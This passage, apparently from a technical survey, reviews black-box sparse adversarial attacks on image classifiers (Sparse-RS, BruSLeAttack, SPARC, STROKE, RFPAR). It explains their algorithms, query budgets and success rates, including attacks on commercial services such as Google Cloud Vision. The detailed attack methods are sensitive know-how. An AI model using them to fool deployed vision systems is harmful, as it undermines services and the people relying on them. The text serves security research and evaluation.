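
The attacker enlarges the result to the size of the image and restricts the attack to pixels where it is at or above its average.

Within the region, the attacker then runs a gradient attack of up to five steps on the surrogate. Each step moves every colour value by 1.5 brightness levels in the direction that most increases the surrogate's error. After each step, the attacker uses one query to check whether the target's top class has changed. If it hasn't after five steps, the attacker starts a black-box attack from the altered image. The target only has to return its top class and that class's probability.

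Xiang and colleagues tried this with two black-box methods. In gradient estimation, colour values shared their queries in groups of 20. In random search, each round queried 50 copies with changes at different pixels and combined the changes from the best 30, for up to 60 rounds. The surrogate was an ordinary VGG16 network, and the test set was 410 pictures of animals, vehicles and traffic signs from a Google search. The successful attacks took these numbers of queries on average:

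| Target | Method | Whole image | Region only | Region and head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Gradient estimation | 35,770 | 19,124 | 8,377 |
| ResNet50 | Random search | 452 | 405 | 223 |
| Inception-V3 | Gradient estimation | 65,189 | 18,186 | 12,627 |
| Inception-V3 | Random search | 895 | 716 | 280 |

With both parts, the attack used 51% to 81% fewer queries. For gradient estimation, the region accounted for 61% of the saving on ResNet50 and 89% on Inception-V3. This makes sense because gradient estimation needs queries for every value it measures. One estimate over a whole 224 by 224 image takes about 15,000 queries, and a smaller region reduces that number in proportion.

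Random search tries 50 copies per round however large the region is, so restricting it to a region helps only if the pixels there are better than average. For random search, the region accounted for just 21% and 29% of the saving, and the head start accounted for the rest. None of the attacks used the head start on the whole image, so the exact split might differ if the head start were added before the region.

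Success rates stayed at 98% or higher in every gradient-estimation test. For random search, adding the surrogate raised the success rate on Inception-V3 from 84% to 93% and did not change it on ResNet50.

These query counts aren't comparable with GreedyPixel's. The random search turned its chosen pixels white, which makes the changes easy to see. When the full method could change each selected pixel by at most 30 brightness levels, it still needed fewer queries on average than an earlier attack that painted pixels white inside a region chosen by a segmentation model, a network trained to outline objects.

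Random search in the Grad-CAM region needed slightly more queries than that earlier attack, averaging 405 compared with 376 on ResNet50 and 716 compared with 678 on Inception-V3. A segmentation model is harder to obtain than a second classifier because it needs training pictures with every object outlined.

### Does the right region matter?

A smaller search area might help even if it were chosen at random. Xiang and colleagues tested this by running the random search on Inception-V3 in three kinds of area: the Grad-CAM region, everything outside it, and random areas covering 20% to 80% of the image.

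| Area searched | Animals | Vehicles | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM region | 85.7% | 92.2% | 83.3% |
| Everything else | 61.3% | 69.6% | 55.1% |
| Random areas | 80–82% | 87–90% | 76–82% |

The differences in queries are clearest on images for which both attacks in a comparison fooled the classifier. For animals, the search took 412 queries inside the Grad-CAM region and 783 outside it. In comparisons with random areas of various sizes, the search took 545 to 571 queries in the Grad-CAM region and 783 to 827 in the random areas. Shrinking the random area from 80% of the image to 20% did not consistently reduce the number of queries. The gain for random search therefore comes from the region's location rather than its size.

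The middle row of the table shows that the background also affects classification. In every category, attacks could cause more than half of the images to be misclassified without changing any pixels that the surrogate identified as important.

### How good the surrogate has to be

An attacker may not have a strong classifier for the target's task. For a test with only two classes, cats and dogs, Xiang and colleagues trained surrogates on small sets of pictures and used them to attack a target with 92.2% accuracy. Each row covers 100 attacked images:

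| Training pictures per class | Surrogate's accuracy | Average queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57.4% | 426 | 79% |
| 100 | 77.2% | 204 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 86.4% | 106 | 99% |
| 5,000 | 88.6% | 71 | 100% |
| No surrogate | – | 445 | 99% |

Two hundred training pictures in total were enough to cut the queries by more than half, but the conditions were favourable. The surrogates were built on VGG16 and the target on the closely related VGG19, so they probably learned similar features. A surrogate for an unknown commercial service may resemble its target much less.

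The weakest surrogate, barely better than guessing, reduced the attack's success rate from 99% to 79%. If an attack is confined to a region that leaves out the pixels it needs, it will fail however many queries it makes. A poor head start can also push the image in an unhelpful direction. GreedyPixel's order is less risky, because an attacker with enough queries can still reach a useful pixel near the bottom of the list.

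A surrogate can also degrade the image if its input size differs from the target's. VGG16 takes 224 by 224 images and Inception-V3 takes 299 by 299, so the attacker had to shrink each image for the surrogate and enlarge it again for the target. Resizing alone visibly degraded the pictures. Xiang and colleagues recommend a surrogate with the same input size as the target. They also suggest combining several surrogates and attacking the union of their regions, which would make the attack less likely to miss important pixels.

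### Attention maps for evolutionary attacks

Evolutionary attacks, which breed altered images from earlier ones, work poorly on large images because every colour value is another quantity to optimise. *PICA* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2021), from a different group than GreedyPixel, used a surrogate to reduce the number of values to optimise.

PICA computes an attention map on a small surrogate network, SqueezeNet, using class activation mapping, the forerunner of Grad-CAM. It keeps every pixel where the map is above zero, a looser rule than keeping only those above the average. It then halves the number of pixels without using the surrogate. To do this, it drops every second pixel in a checkerboard pattern, on the grounds that neighbouring pixels carry similar information and changing both is redundant.

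An evolutionary algorithm then changes the remaining pixels, using a population of 50 altered images. It minimizes both the probability of the true class and the overall size of the change. An image survives if no other image beats it on both measures, and the algorithm favors images unlike the rest. At the end, the attacker picks the image that fools the target with the smallest change.

In tests on 100 ImageNet pictures with 10,000 evaluations per attack, PICA lowered the accuracy of ResNet-101 from 85% to 0% and of Inception-v3 from 83% to 2%. An earlier evolutionary attack on the whole image lowered accuracy to 7% and 18%, respectively.

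The comparison doesn't show how many queries were saved, because it reports the accuracy left at the end rather than the number of queries before the first success. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the pixel choice, because the earlier attack used a different evolutionary algorithm. Wang, Yin and colleagues tested the attention map and the checkerboard separately, but each time on a single image, and they judged the results by how the changes looked. Xiang and colleagues' region tests are much stronger evidence that a surrogate's map identifies useful pixels.

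Wang, Yin and colleagues (2022) kept the same design in *PISA* and renamed the checkerboard step "pixel skipping". Like PICA, PISA works with any evolutionary algorithm that can handle several goals. They found it more competitive on high-resolution images than earlier black-box attacks, including evolutionary ones.

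## Learning each pixel's influence from the target's replies

An attacker without a surrogate has to learn which pixels matter from the target's replies. Measuring the pixels one by one would use up the query budget, but the attacker can start attacking immediately and use each query both to try a change and to record whether it helped.

### Random swaps without a memory

Sparse-RS, the sparse attack by Croce and colleagues, keeps no such record, so it shows how far an attacker can get without learning. With a limit of k pixels, it works as follows:

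1. Choose k pixels at random. Set each of their colour values to its minimum or maximum, again at random, which gives every pixel one of eight colours.
2. Restore some of these pixels to their original colours and recolour the same number of other pixels, chosen at random.
3. Query the target with the new image. Keep the swap if the loss fell, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat from step 2, swapping fewer pixels at a time as the budget runs down.

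By changing 150 pixels, the attack fooled the ImageNet classifier VGG-16 on every image the model had classified correctly. It took a mean of 171 queries and a median of 25. With 50 pixels and a cap of 10,000 queries, the robust error was 98.2% on VGG-16 and 95.8% on ResNet-50.

Croce and colleagues also adapted the saliency map of Papernot and colleagues into an attack that changes the pixels with the largest gradients. The robust error on ResNet-50 was 44.8% with gradients estimated from queries and 39.6% with the target's true gradients. A ranking can therefore do much worse than random swaps, even if it comes from the target, probably because gradients are a poor guide to the effect of large changes.

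The weak point of random swaps is that they throw out useful pixels. Croce and colleagues analyse a simplified target, a linear one with on-or-off inputs, and assume that any k of the m most useful pixels are good enough. Suppose i useful pixels are already in place and the attack swaps one pixel at a time. A swap makes progress only if it removes one of the k − i others and brings in one of the m − i useful pixels still outside. For an image of d pixels, this step takes an average of

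k / (k − i) × (d − k) / (m − i)

queries, and the total is the sum over i from 0 to k − 1. The first factor is the price of not knowing which pixels to keep. The second is the price of not knowing which to bring in.

For an image of 50,176 pixels, 5,000 of them useful, an attack that changes 50 pixels needs about 2,270 queries. If it never removed a useful pixel, it would need about 500, because the first factor would always be 1. With 500 changes, the total would fall from about 36,900 to 5,200. Real classifiers aren't linear, but these estimates suggest that remembering which pixels to keep could save many queries, especially when the attack changes many pixels.

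### One fixed colour for every pixel

Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2024), in *BruSLeAttack*, added such a memory. They first simplified the problem by fixing the colours. Before the attack starts, it generates a random picture x′ of the same size as the original image x, with every colour value at its minimum or maximum. If the attack changes a pixel, the new colour comes from the same place in x′. The attack then only has to choose a mask u, a grid with a 1 at every changed pixel and a 0 elsewhere:

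altered image = u × x′ + (1 − u) × x.

Vo and colleagues describe this search space as eight times smaller than that of Sparse-RS, but that is the ratio for a single pixel. For a mask of 50 pixels, the ratio is 8^50, or about 10^45.

The drawback is that a pixel may have the wrong colour in x′, and the attack can't correct it. In practice this seems to matter little. On CIFAR-10, with 10 changed pixels and 500 queries, 68.2% of targeted attacks succeeded. Offering two random colours per pixel lowered this to 60.1%, because the search had more options to explore with the same number of queries. Ten repetitions with new random pictures gave success rates between 68.1% and 68.7%, so the average over 9,000 attacks is stable, although luck could still decide the outcome on a single image.

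The random picture also gives the attack a first guess at which pixels to try. The dissimilarity map records how far each pixel's colour would move:

M = (|R − R′| + |G − G′| + |B − B′|) / 3.

A pixel with a large M moves the image further in one step, so the attack prioritizes it. Computing the map requires no queries, but the map contains no information about the target.

### How the record changes the odds

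BruSLeAttack starts with ten random masks of B pixels each and keeps the one with the lowest loss. In each later round, it does the following:

1. Draw b pixels from the current mask to keep, with probabilities proportional to θ, the attack's estimate of each pixel's influence.
2. Draw B − b new pixels from outside the mask, with probabilities proportional to θ × M.
3. Query the target. Accept the new mask if the loss fell, and otherwise return to the old one.
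4. Update θ, whether or not the attack accepted the new mask.

The attack is meant to replace many pixels at first and few later on. The share it replaces in round t is

λ_t = λ_0 × (t^(−0.24) + 0.997^t).

For untargeted attacks, λ_0 is 0.3, so the share is about 60% in the first round and 7% in round 1,000. The paper prints the exponent as 0.24, without the minus sign. This must be a mistake, because a positive exponent would push the share past 100% after about 40 rounds.

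The estimate θ is a list of probabilities, one for each pixel, that add up to 1. Its prior is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over such lists, with a parameter α for every pixel. All these parameters start at 1, which favours no pixel. The update needs two counts per pixel:

- n is the number of rounds in which the pixel was in the old mask, the new mask or both. Pixels in the initial mask start at 1 and all others at 0.
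- a is the number of times the attack took the pixel out and the loss failed to fall.

The posterior parameter and the new estimate are

α_posterior = α_prior + (a + z) / (n + z) − 1,

θ = α_posterior / (sum of α_posterior over all pixels),

where z = 0.01 prevents division by zero. One equation in the paper raises a for the pixel that came in. The text and the pseudocode both raise it for the pixel that went out, which is the version that makes sense.

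Since the prior is 1, α_posterior is (a + z) / (n + z), which never exceeds 1. The standard update for a Dirichlet prior instead adds a count of how often each option came up, so it can only raise the parameters. In effect, the attack scores each pixel by how often removing it failed to help, relative to how often the pixel was involved.

### Two updates by hand

For example, an attack on an image of five pixels, A to E, might change three pixels at a time and replace one of the three each round. The first mask contains A, B and C, and the loss is 0.40. The dissimilarity map's values are 0.8 for D and 0.4 for E.

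In round 1, θ is 0.2 for every pixel, so A, B and C are equally likely to be removed. Suppose the attack removes A. The probability that D replaces it is two thirds, because D's dissimilarity is twice E's. Suppose the attack picks D. The loss rises to 0.55, so the attack goes back to A, B and C and adds one to A's count of failed removals.

In round 2, the attack almost certainly keeps A, whose chance of being dropped has fallen from one in three to about one in 5,000. Suppose it drops C. It then has a 98% chance of adding E, despite E's lower dissimilarity, because it has already tried D. With E added, the loss falls to 0.20, and the attack accepts the mask A, B, E.

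| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ at the start | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| a and n after round 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| α after round 1 | 0.502 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 1.000 |
| θ after round 1 | 0.330 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.657 |
| a and n after round 2 | 1 and 3 | 0 and 3 | 0 and 3 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| α after round 2 | 0.336 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
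| θ after round 2 | 0.927 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.027 | 0.027 |

After a single failed removal, the update gave A about a hundred times the weight of B and C. The loss may have risen in round 1 only because D was a bad choice, so the evidence for such a large difference is weak. The problem is worse in early rounds, when the attack replaces many pixels at once and credits all the removed ones if the loss doesn't fall.

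The table also shows that an untried pixel has the highest possible α. An ImageNet image has tens of thousands of untried pixels, so nearly all the pixels the attack adds are ones it has never used. It chooses among them by dissimilarity, which gives no information about their influence. BruSLeAttack therefore mainly learns which pixels to keep, and learns little about which to try next. It reduces the first factor in the sum for Sparse-RS and barely changes the second.

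### Success at the same budget

Vo and colleagues compared the two methods on ImageNet using 1,000 targeted attacks, with five target classes for each of 200 images. One of the models they attacked was ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which builds its answer from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Another was ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and can relate any patch to any other from its first layer.

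| Target | Pixels changed | Queries | Sparse-RS | BruSLeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 200 | 4,000 | 49.9% | 57.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 200 | 10,000 | 79.1% | 82.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 500 | 4,000 | 69.3% | 88.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 500 | 10,000 | 94.3% | 97.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 200 | 4,000 | 21.5% | 26.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 200 | 10,000 | 45.2% | 49.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 500 | 4,000 | 43.1% | 56.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 500 | 10,000 | 74.3% | 86.8% |

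BruSLeAttack did better in every row. Its lead was much larger with 500 pixels than with 200 in three of the four pairings of model and query count, and about the same in the fourth, ResNet-50 after 10,000 queries. This mostly fits the idea that remembering what to keep helps most when the mask is large. With 500 pixels on ResNet-50, BruSLeAttack reached 94.2% after 6,000 queries, while Sparse-RS took 10,000 to reach 94.3%.

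The rows for 4,000 queries may overstate BruSLeAttack's lead. Sparse-RS makes smaller swaps as it uses up its query budget, so a run planned for 10,000 queries is still making large swaps at 4,000. If the 4,000-query figures come from such runs, Sparse-RS could have done better with a schedule made for 4,000. The rows for 10,000 queries don't have this problem, and in them BruSLeAttack leads by between three and four percentage points in three cases and by 12.5 in the fourth.

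In untargeted attacks, the gap between BruSLeAttack and Sparse-RS was small. With 100 pixels and 5,000 queries, BruSLeAttack succeeded on 98.6% of images against ResNet-50 and Sparse-RS on 95.4%. Against the transformer, the rates were 92.6% and 92.2%, a difference of two images in 500. With only 20 pixels, BruSLeAttack led by six percentage points on ResNet-50 and 0.3 points on the transformer.

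On smaller images, BruSLeAttack's advantage was mostly speed. With 40 pixels on CIFAR-10, it led by 80.4% to 75.9% after 100 queries and by 98.5% to 98.0% after 500. Vo and colleagues also ran 60,094 targeted attacks on STL-10, whose photographs are 96 by 96 pixels. With 50 pixels, the lead was 4.6 points after 1,000 queries and 2.5 after 4,000, differences too large to be explained by chance over that many attacks.

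The transformer was harder to fool in every test. Vo and colleagues suggest that it can draw on the whole image when a few pixels are corrupted. Their sample images show that the attack could fool ResNet-50 without changing pixels in the region that Grad-CAM marked as important. This agrees with Xiang and colleagues' finding that attacks on the background often work, and it supports learning from the target instead of confining the search to a region.

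Vo and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision on ten images, with a limit of about 250 pixels and 5,000 queries per image. The service returned scores for a varying number of labels, so the attack used the gap between the top label's score and that of the chosen wrong label. BruSLeAttack forced the chosen label on all ten images, using 99 to about 3,800 queries per image. Sparse-RS ran out of queries on five. Ten images are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that the attack can work with incomplete scores. In 2026, *Random Logit Scaling* still used BruSLeAttack as the state-of-the-art sparse score-based attack.

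### How much of the gain comes from learning

BruSLeAttack differs from Sparse-RS in its fixed colours, its dissimilarity map and its schedule as well as its memory. To test whether the fixed colours explain the gain, Vo and colleagues gave them to Sparse-RS. After 4,000 queries against ResNet-50, the targeted success rates were:

| Pixels changed | Sparse-RS | Sparse-RS with fixed colours | BruSLeAttack |
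|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 49.9% | 49.2% | 57.3% |
| 300 | 59.6% | 58.7% | 75.1% |
| 400 | 65.8% | 62.9% | 84.3% |
| 500 | 69.3% | 67.3% | 88.6% |

The fixed colours alone made Sparse-RS slightly worse. A smaller search space is no help by itself, at least for random swaps.

This version of Sparse-RS also lacked the dissimilarity map, so Vo and colleagues removed the map from BruSLeAttack in a separate test on 500 pairs of an image and a target class. With 300 pixels and 4,000 queries, Sparse-RS succeeded in 57.6% of cases, BruSLeAttack without the map in 71.6%, and the full attack in 75.6%. The map accounts for 4 of the 18 percentage points between Sparse-RS and the full attack, and the memory and the schedule together account for the other 14. Freezing θ at its starting value and changing nothing else would have separated the effects of these two.

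With only 100 pixels, the memory made no visible difference. After 10,000 queries, the success rates were 38.4% for Sparse-RS, 38.2% for BruSLeAttack without the map and 40.4% with it. A difference of two points across 500 cases could be due to chance. A small mask contains fewer pixels to protect, and finding good new ones, which BruSLeAttack barely learns to do, may matter more.

### BruSLeAttack and GreedyPixel

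Wang and colleagues compared BruSLeAttack with their own surrogate-guided attack, GreedyPixel. They set no limit on epsilon, so each changed pixel could take any colour, and capped both attacks at 20,000 queries.

| Target | Attack | Average queries | Success rate | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet (CIFAR-10) | BruSLeAttack | 367 | 98.7% | 10 |
| WideResNet (CIFAR-10) | GreedyPixel | 318 | 100% | at most 40 on average |
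| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | BruSLeAttack | 913 | 98.0% | 50 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | GreedyPixel | 980 | 99.9% | at most 122 on average |
| VGG-19 (ImageNet) | BruSLeAttack | 391 | 99.3% | 50 |
| VGG-19 (ImageNet) | GreedyPixel | 477 | 99.9% | at most 60 on average |

The GreedyPixel figures in the last column follow from its eight queries per pixel. They are upper limits, because the attack leaves a pixel unchanged if no colour helps.

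The attacks are nearly equal on ResNet-50, and GreedyPixel's 1.9-point lead may come entirely from its looser limit on changed pixels. BruSLeAttack could change only 50 pixels of an ImageNet image, while GreedyPixel could move to a new pixel every eight queries, up to 2,500 before the query budget ran out. GreedyPixel could therefore keep working on images where BruSLeAttack fails because no set of 50 pixels can change the classification.

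Average pixel counts also don't show how the count varies from image to image. BruSLeAttack always fills its whole mask, even on an easy image, whereas GreedyPixel stops at the first success. GreedyPixel may change more pixels on average, but its images were closer to the originals on a standard measure of visual difference (0.023 against 0.062 on ResNet-50, where lower is better).

A cap of 400 queries would restrict GreedyPixel to 50 pixels and make the pixel limits equal. Wang and colleagues used this cap when they attacked Google Cloud Vision and Amazon Rekognition, and the correct class's score fell, sometimes to zero. But they didn't report a success rate or try BruSLeAttack on the same images. The comparison doesn't show whether an attacker with a strict pixel limit would do better with a surrogate's ranking or a record of the target's replies.

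### Ranking groups of pixels

BruSLeAttack learns about each pixel separately, although neighbouring pixels often have similar effects. *SPARC* (Ho, Nguyen and Le, ESANN conference, April 2026) pools measurements from neighbouring pixels. It divides the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar colour, and ranks the superpixels.

SPARC ranks superpixels by hiding random sets of them and querying the target with the rest of the image. A superpixel's importance is the average score of the original class over all the queries that left it visible. The attack then changes the superpixels in order of importance, in batches of 5% with a minimum of two per batch. Every pixel in a superpixel changes by the same amount, and more important superpixels get larger changes. If the prediction has not changed, a second phase makes stronger changes to the top 5%.

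In untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, SPARC fooled the Inception-V3 classifier 99.6% of the time with an average of 72 queries. The next lowest average in the comparison was 383, with 98.6% success. Ho and colleagues say their query count includes the queries for the ranking.

The paper doesn't state how many masks were used, but if the number was the same for every image, it must have been below the average of 72 queries, because each attack has to finish ranking the superpixels before it changes anything. With masks that hide half the superpixels, each importance value would be an average over at most about 35 queries, and random differences in what else was visible would make it noisy. A rough ranking may be enough, since the attack works through the superpixels in batches and needs at most about 20 batches to cover the image.

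Ho and colleagues report no run with the superpixels in random order, so the low query count could come partly from changing whole patches at once, which tests many pixels with a single query. The rival attacks also had different limits on the size of the change, but this probably didn't help SPARC, because its changes were smaller on average than any of theirs.

In targeted attacks, SPARC averaged 1,614 queries but succeeded only 65.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a rival that averaged 2,730. It also needed example images of the target class to suggest directions for the changes. If every failed attack had run to the nominal cap of 20,000 queries, the average would have been at least 6,860. So either the average leaves out failures or many attacks stopped early, which happens when the method uses up its allowance for changes. The targeted query count is therefore weak evidence that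 SPARC is efficient.

### Can simple strokes do as well?

*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) groups pixels without learning anything about them. It covers parts of the image with thin rectangles of random position, angle and colour, most of them 24 pixels long and one or two wide. The attack tries 25 random strokes, keeps the best one and repeats until the strokes cover about 1% or 2% of the image. It then takes strokes out one at a time and tries 25 replacements for each, keeping any that lower the score of the true class.

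At 2% coverage, or about 1,000 pixels of an ImageNet image, and up to 10,000 queries, untargeted success was 98.4% on ResNet-50 with an average of 796 queries, and 100% on VGG-16 with an average of 176. BruSLeAttack reached 98.6% on ResNet-50 with only 100 pixels and at most 5,000 queries. Even Sparse-RS, which also learns nothing, fooled a version of VGG-16 on every image with only 150 free pixels and 171 queries.

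Gupta and colleagues did not run BruSLeAttack or the version of Sparse-RS that changes free pixels. They compared strokes with other patch attacks, including TPA, an older attack that uses reinforcement learning. TPA reached only 57.0% on ResNet-50 at 2%, although that figure comes from an earlier paper and not from a rerun. The closest match with BruSLeAttack is the targeted setting, where both papers report results for 1% of the pixels and a cap of 10,000 queries:

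| Target | STROKE | Sparse-RS | BruSLeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 31.8% | 94.3% | 97.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 69.6% | 74.3% | 86.8% |

The test images differ, and STROKE's 1% is an average over a batch, so some images may exceed it. Neither difference is likely to explain the 66-point gap on ResNet-50, where simple strokes don't match the learned attack. On the transformer, they come closer to Sparse-RS than to BruSLeAttack.

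The comparison puts STROKE at a disadvantage in one respect, because its pixels have to form connected bars while the other two attacks can place theirs anywhere. Bars are easier to imagine as scratches or tape on a real object, but when Gupta and colleagues photographed their altered images with a phone, the untargeted success rate fell from 99% to 46%.

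## Training a small network while the attack runs

BruSLeAttack scores pixels separately, but in a neural network the same weights affect the output for the whole image, so training on one reply can change the output for many pixels. Training data is scarce, however, because an attack on one image may collect only a few hundred replies, while networks usually train on many thousands of examples.

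*PatchAttack* (2020), which predates the attacks below, used the target classifier's outputs to train an agent that placed plain-coloured rectangles on the image one after another. The agent was rewarded for lowering the true class's probability and penalised for the area covered. According to *Amnesia as a Catalyst for Enhancing Black Box Pixel Attacks* (Song, Ko and Jung, NeurIPS 2024), PatchAttack has to cover at least 3% of the image, which is about 1,500 pixels at 224 by 224. The same paper introduces RFPAR (Remember and Forget Pixel Attack using Reinforcement Learning), which changes scattered single pixels.

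### A reward in place of a gradient

RFPAR's policy is a convolutional network that takes the image as input and outputs the means and standard deviations of normal distributions. The attack draws a pixel's horizontal position, vertical position, and red, green and blue values from these distributions. It then sets each colour value to zero or its maximum, which again gives eight possible colours.

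The attack then queries the target with the altered image x′ and computes the reward

r = p(x) − p(x′) + b,

where p is the probability of the true class, and b is 1 if the target misclassifies x′ and 0 otherwise. In the earlier example with cats, dogs and foxes, a change that lowers the cat's probability from 0.66 to 0.49 earns 0.17. A change that lowers it to 0.35 and makes the classifier answer "dog" earns 0.31 + 1 = 1.31.

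Without the target's gradient, the network learns from a policy gradient, computed with an algorithm called REINFORCE. If π(a | x) is the probability density that the policy gives to action a for image x, then

slope of the expected reward ≈ (1/n) × Σ r_i × ∇ log π(a_i | x),

where the sum runs over n sampled actions and ∇ means the slopes with respect to the network's own weights. The attacker can compute every part of this except r_i, which takes one query. *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022) used the same average to train an agent that chooses where to put a patch.

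For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the slope of log π with respect to the mean is (a − μ) / σ². Suppose the horizontal position has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The attack tries position 130, which earns 0.10, and position 80, which earns 0.02. The estimate is

(0.10 × 30/400 + 0.02 × (−20)/400) / 2 = 0.00325.

It is positive, so the update moves the mean to the right, toward the more useful pixel.

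Such an estimate is very noisy. With two pixels per image, a single reward depends on ten choices, five for each pixel, and the formula can't separate the choices that affected the reward from the rest. If a pixel at position 130 earned a high reward only because of its colour, the mean still moves toward 130.

### Remembering and forgetting

RFPAR copes with the shortage of replies by giving the network a small task. It looks for a few good pixels, keeps them and starts again:

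1. Draw N pixels and their colours from the policy, and query the target with the altered image.
2. Update the policy with the reward.
3. Store the image and its reward in memory if the reward is the highest so far.
4. Repeat until the rewards have levelled off. By default, this means three rounds in a row in which no new reward beats the stored one by 5% or more.
5. Reset the network and the memory, and return to step 1 with the best image as the new starting point.

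The attack ends when the target misclassifies the image or after 100 of these cycles. The number of pixels per cycle is 1% of the average of the image's height and width. For a 224 by 224 image, this is 2.24, or two whole pixels. Two pixels were enough in one published example, where the target classified a picture of a rooster as a "coil".

Song, Ko and Jung (2024) stop training the policy early because training it fully would waste queries, according to the slides for their conference talk, *Amnesia as a Catalyst for Enhancing Black Box Attacks*.

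An earlier version used many steps, in which the policy added one pixel at a time and learned from the whole sequence. The training signal fluctuated because the same set of pixels can be added in any order. Ten pixels have 3,628,800 possible orders, which all produce the same image but can give the policy different returns. Treating each cycle as a single step removes this problem.

The one-step method works only if each small change helps by itself. Song and colleagues support this with the intermediate value theorem: if the full set of changes lowers the true class's probability, then some image in between has a probability in between. But the theorem only guarantees such an image on the straight line from the original to the final one, where every pixel has changed by the same fraction. Song and colleagues separately assume that changing one or two of the pixels fully, and the others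 not at all, will also lower the probability. That assumption would fail if the pixels interacted, as in the AND network.

### Results on ImageNet

Song and colleagues attacked six ImageNet classifiers, using 1,000 correctly classified images for each, one from every class. They compared RFPAR with Pixle, with the one-pixel method of Su and colleagues and with ScratchThat, which evolves curved scratches. Two of the targets were ResNeXt50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B, a vision transformer:

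| Target | Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Changed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt50 | RFPAR | 95.3% | 442 | 138 |
| ResNeXt50 | Pixle | 89.1% | 663 | 538 |
| ResNeXt50 | ScratchThat | 38.1% | 1,400 | 95 |
| ResNeXt50 | OnePixel | 8.1% | 5,100 | 15 |
| ViT-B | RFPAR | 64.1% | 613 | 211 |
| ViT-B | Pixle | 51.4% | 728 | 286 |
| ViT-B | ScratchThat | 40.9% | 9,418 | 420 |
| ViT-B | OnePixel | 9.3% | 1,453 | 15 |

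On the other four targets, all convolutional, RFPAR succeeded on 86.6% to 95.0% of images. Across all six targets, its success rate was about 12 percentage points higher than Pixle's on average, and it used 26% fewer queries.

The last column counts changed colour values rather than pixels, because the paper defines L0 as the number of non-zero entries in the change. OnePixel's constant count of 15 fits this definition, since five pixels have 15 colour values. At three values per pixel, RFPAR's 138 values cover at least 46 pixels, and its 211 values on ViT-B cover at least 70.

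The other attacks may not have run under equal conditions. ScratchThat used 1,400 queries on ResNeXt50 but more than 8,000 on each of the other targets, while OnePixel used 5,100 on ResNeXt50 and fewer than 1,500 on each of the others. When Pomponi and colleagues retested OnePixel on a different ImageNet classifier with about as many queries, it succeeded on 48% of images, compared with 8.1% in the table. The gap is large enough to suggest that the settings differed as well as the classifiers.

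The comparison also leaves out Sparse-RS and BruSLeAttack, which were both available by 2024. With 100 pixels and at most 5,000 queries, each had succeeded on more than 92% of images against ViT-B/16 and against ResNet-50, an older relative of ResNeXt50. RFPAR succeeded on 95.3% of images against ResNeXt50, but with a looser limit of about 200 pixels. Against ViT-B it reached only 83.4%, with an average of 995 queries, even after Song and colleagues doubled the number of cycles to 200, which allows up to 400 pixels. RFPAR may need fewer queries on the images where it succeeds, but without a test on the same target there is no basis for calling it the best sparse attack.

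Average queries are hard to compare because the paper doesn't say whether they include failed attacks, though they probably don't. On ViT-H, a larger transformer, 37.8% of attacks failed after 100 cycles. If each failure had changed two new pixels per cycle, or about 600 values in total, the failures alone would have raised the average to 227, but the reported average is 166. Pixels that the attack picked more than once could explain part of the difference.

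The company Robot Flow Labs' model card for *DEF-rfpar* lists a rerun on 200 images with 94.0% success and 454 queries on ResNeXt50, close to the original results. This is weak evidence because the card gives few details and misquotes the original figures as about 93% and 500 queries.

RFPAR can also attack object detectors, which draw boxes around the things they find. The reward is then the total drop in confidence across all objects, plus the number of objects the detector no longer finds. Against the detector YOLOv8, RFPAR reduced a standard accuracy measure by 0.29 with 1,270 queries on average, while an evolutionary attack used 2,691 for the same reduction.

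### How much can the policy learn?

At two pixels per cycle, changing 138 values on ResNeXt50 takes at least 23 cycles. The attack used 442 queries on average, which leaves at most about 19 per cycle for a freshly reset network to learn which of 50,176 pixels to change.

The paper's ablation, a test that removes one part at a time, covers the memory and the reset but not the learning. Song and colleagues plotted the success rates without printing the numbers. The memory raised them considerably. Adding resets to the memory raised them further, while resets alone made almost no difference. The query counts, averaged over the six targets, were:

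| Version | Average queries |
|---|---|
| Neither | 552 |
| Reset only | 438 |
| Memory only | 755 |
| Memory and reset | 507 |

The version with only a memory used the most queries, so its higher success rate may partly reflect a longer search. The full attack did better than both that version and the one with neither part while using fewer queries than either, so a longer search doesn't explain its advantage over them.

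A version of RFPAR with the memory and the cycles but without a trained policy would have been more informative. It would be a form of random search, trying random pairs of pixels and keeping the best of each cycle. If it did about as well as RFPAR, the network would contribute little. This is plausible because Sparse-RS does well with random choices alone, and none of the published results rule it out.

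### One network for many images

The policy would have much more to learn from if a single network were trained on the replies for a whole batch of images. Song and colleagues never state whether the attack works this way, but some details suggest that it does. They check the rewards after "each epoch of data", and an epoch normally means one pass over a set of examples. They also justify the memory by saying that without it, the policy tends to find weaknesses that the clean images share, which a network trained on one image couldn't do.

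The running times are also consistent with batching. RFPAR attacked the 1,000 images for MNASNet, one of the convolutional targets, in 20 minutes with an average of 442 queries per image, or about 370 queries a second. Pixle took just over three hours and made about 55 queries a second, although it has no network to train. Sending images to the target in batches would explain RFPAR's speed, but it wouldn't prove that the images shared a policy.

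If the policy learned from hundreds of images at once, the average of 442 queries per image depends on that shared training, and an attacker with a single image might need more. Testing one image at a time would settle the question, but the paper doesn't include such a test.

### From a single cluster to a map

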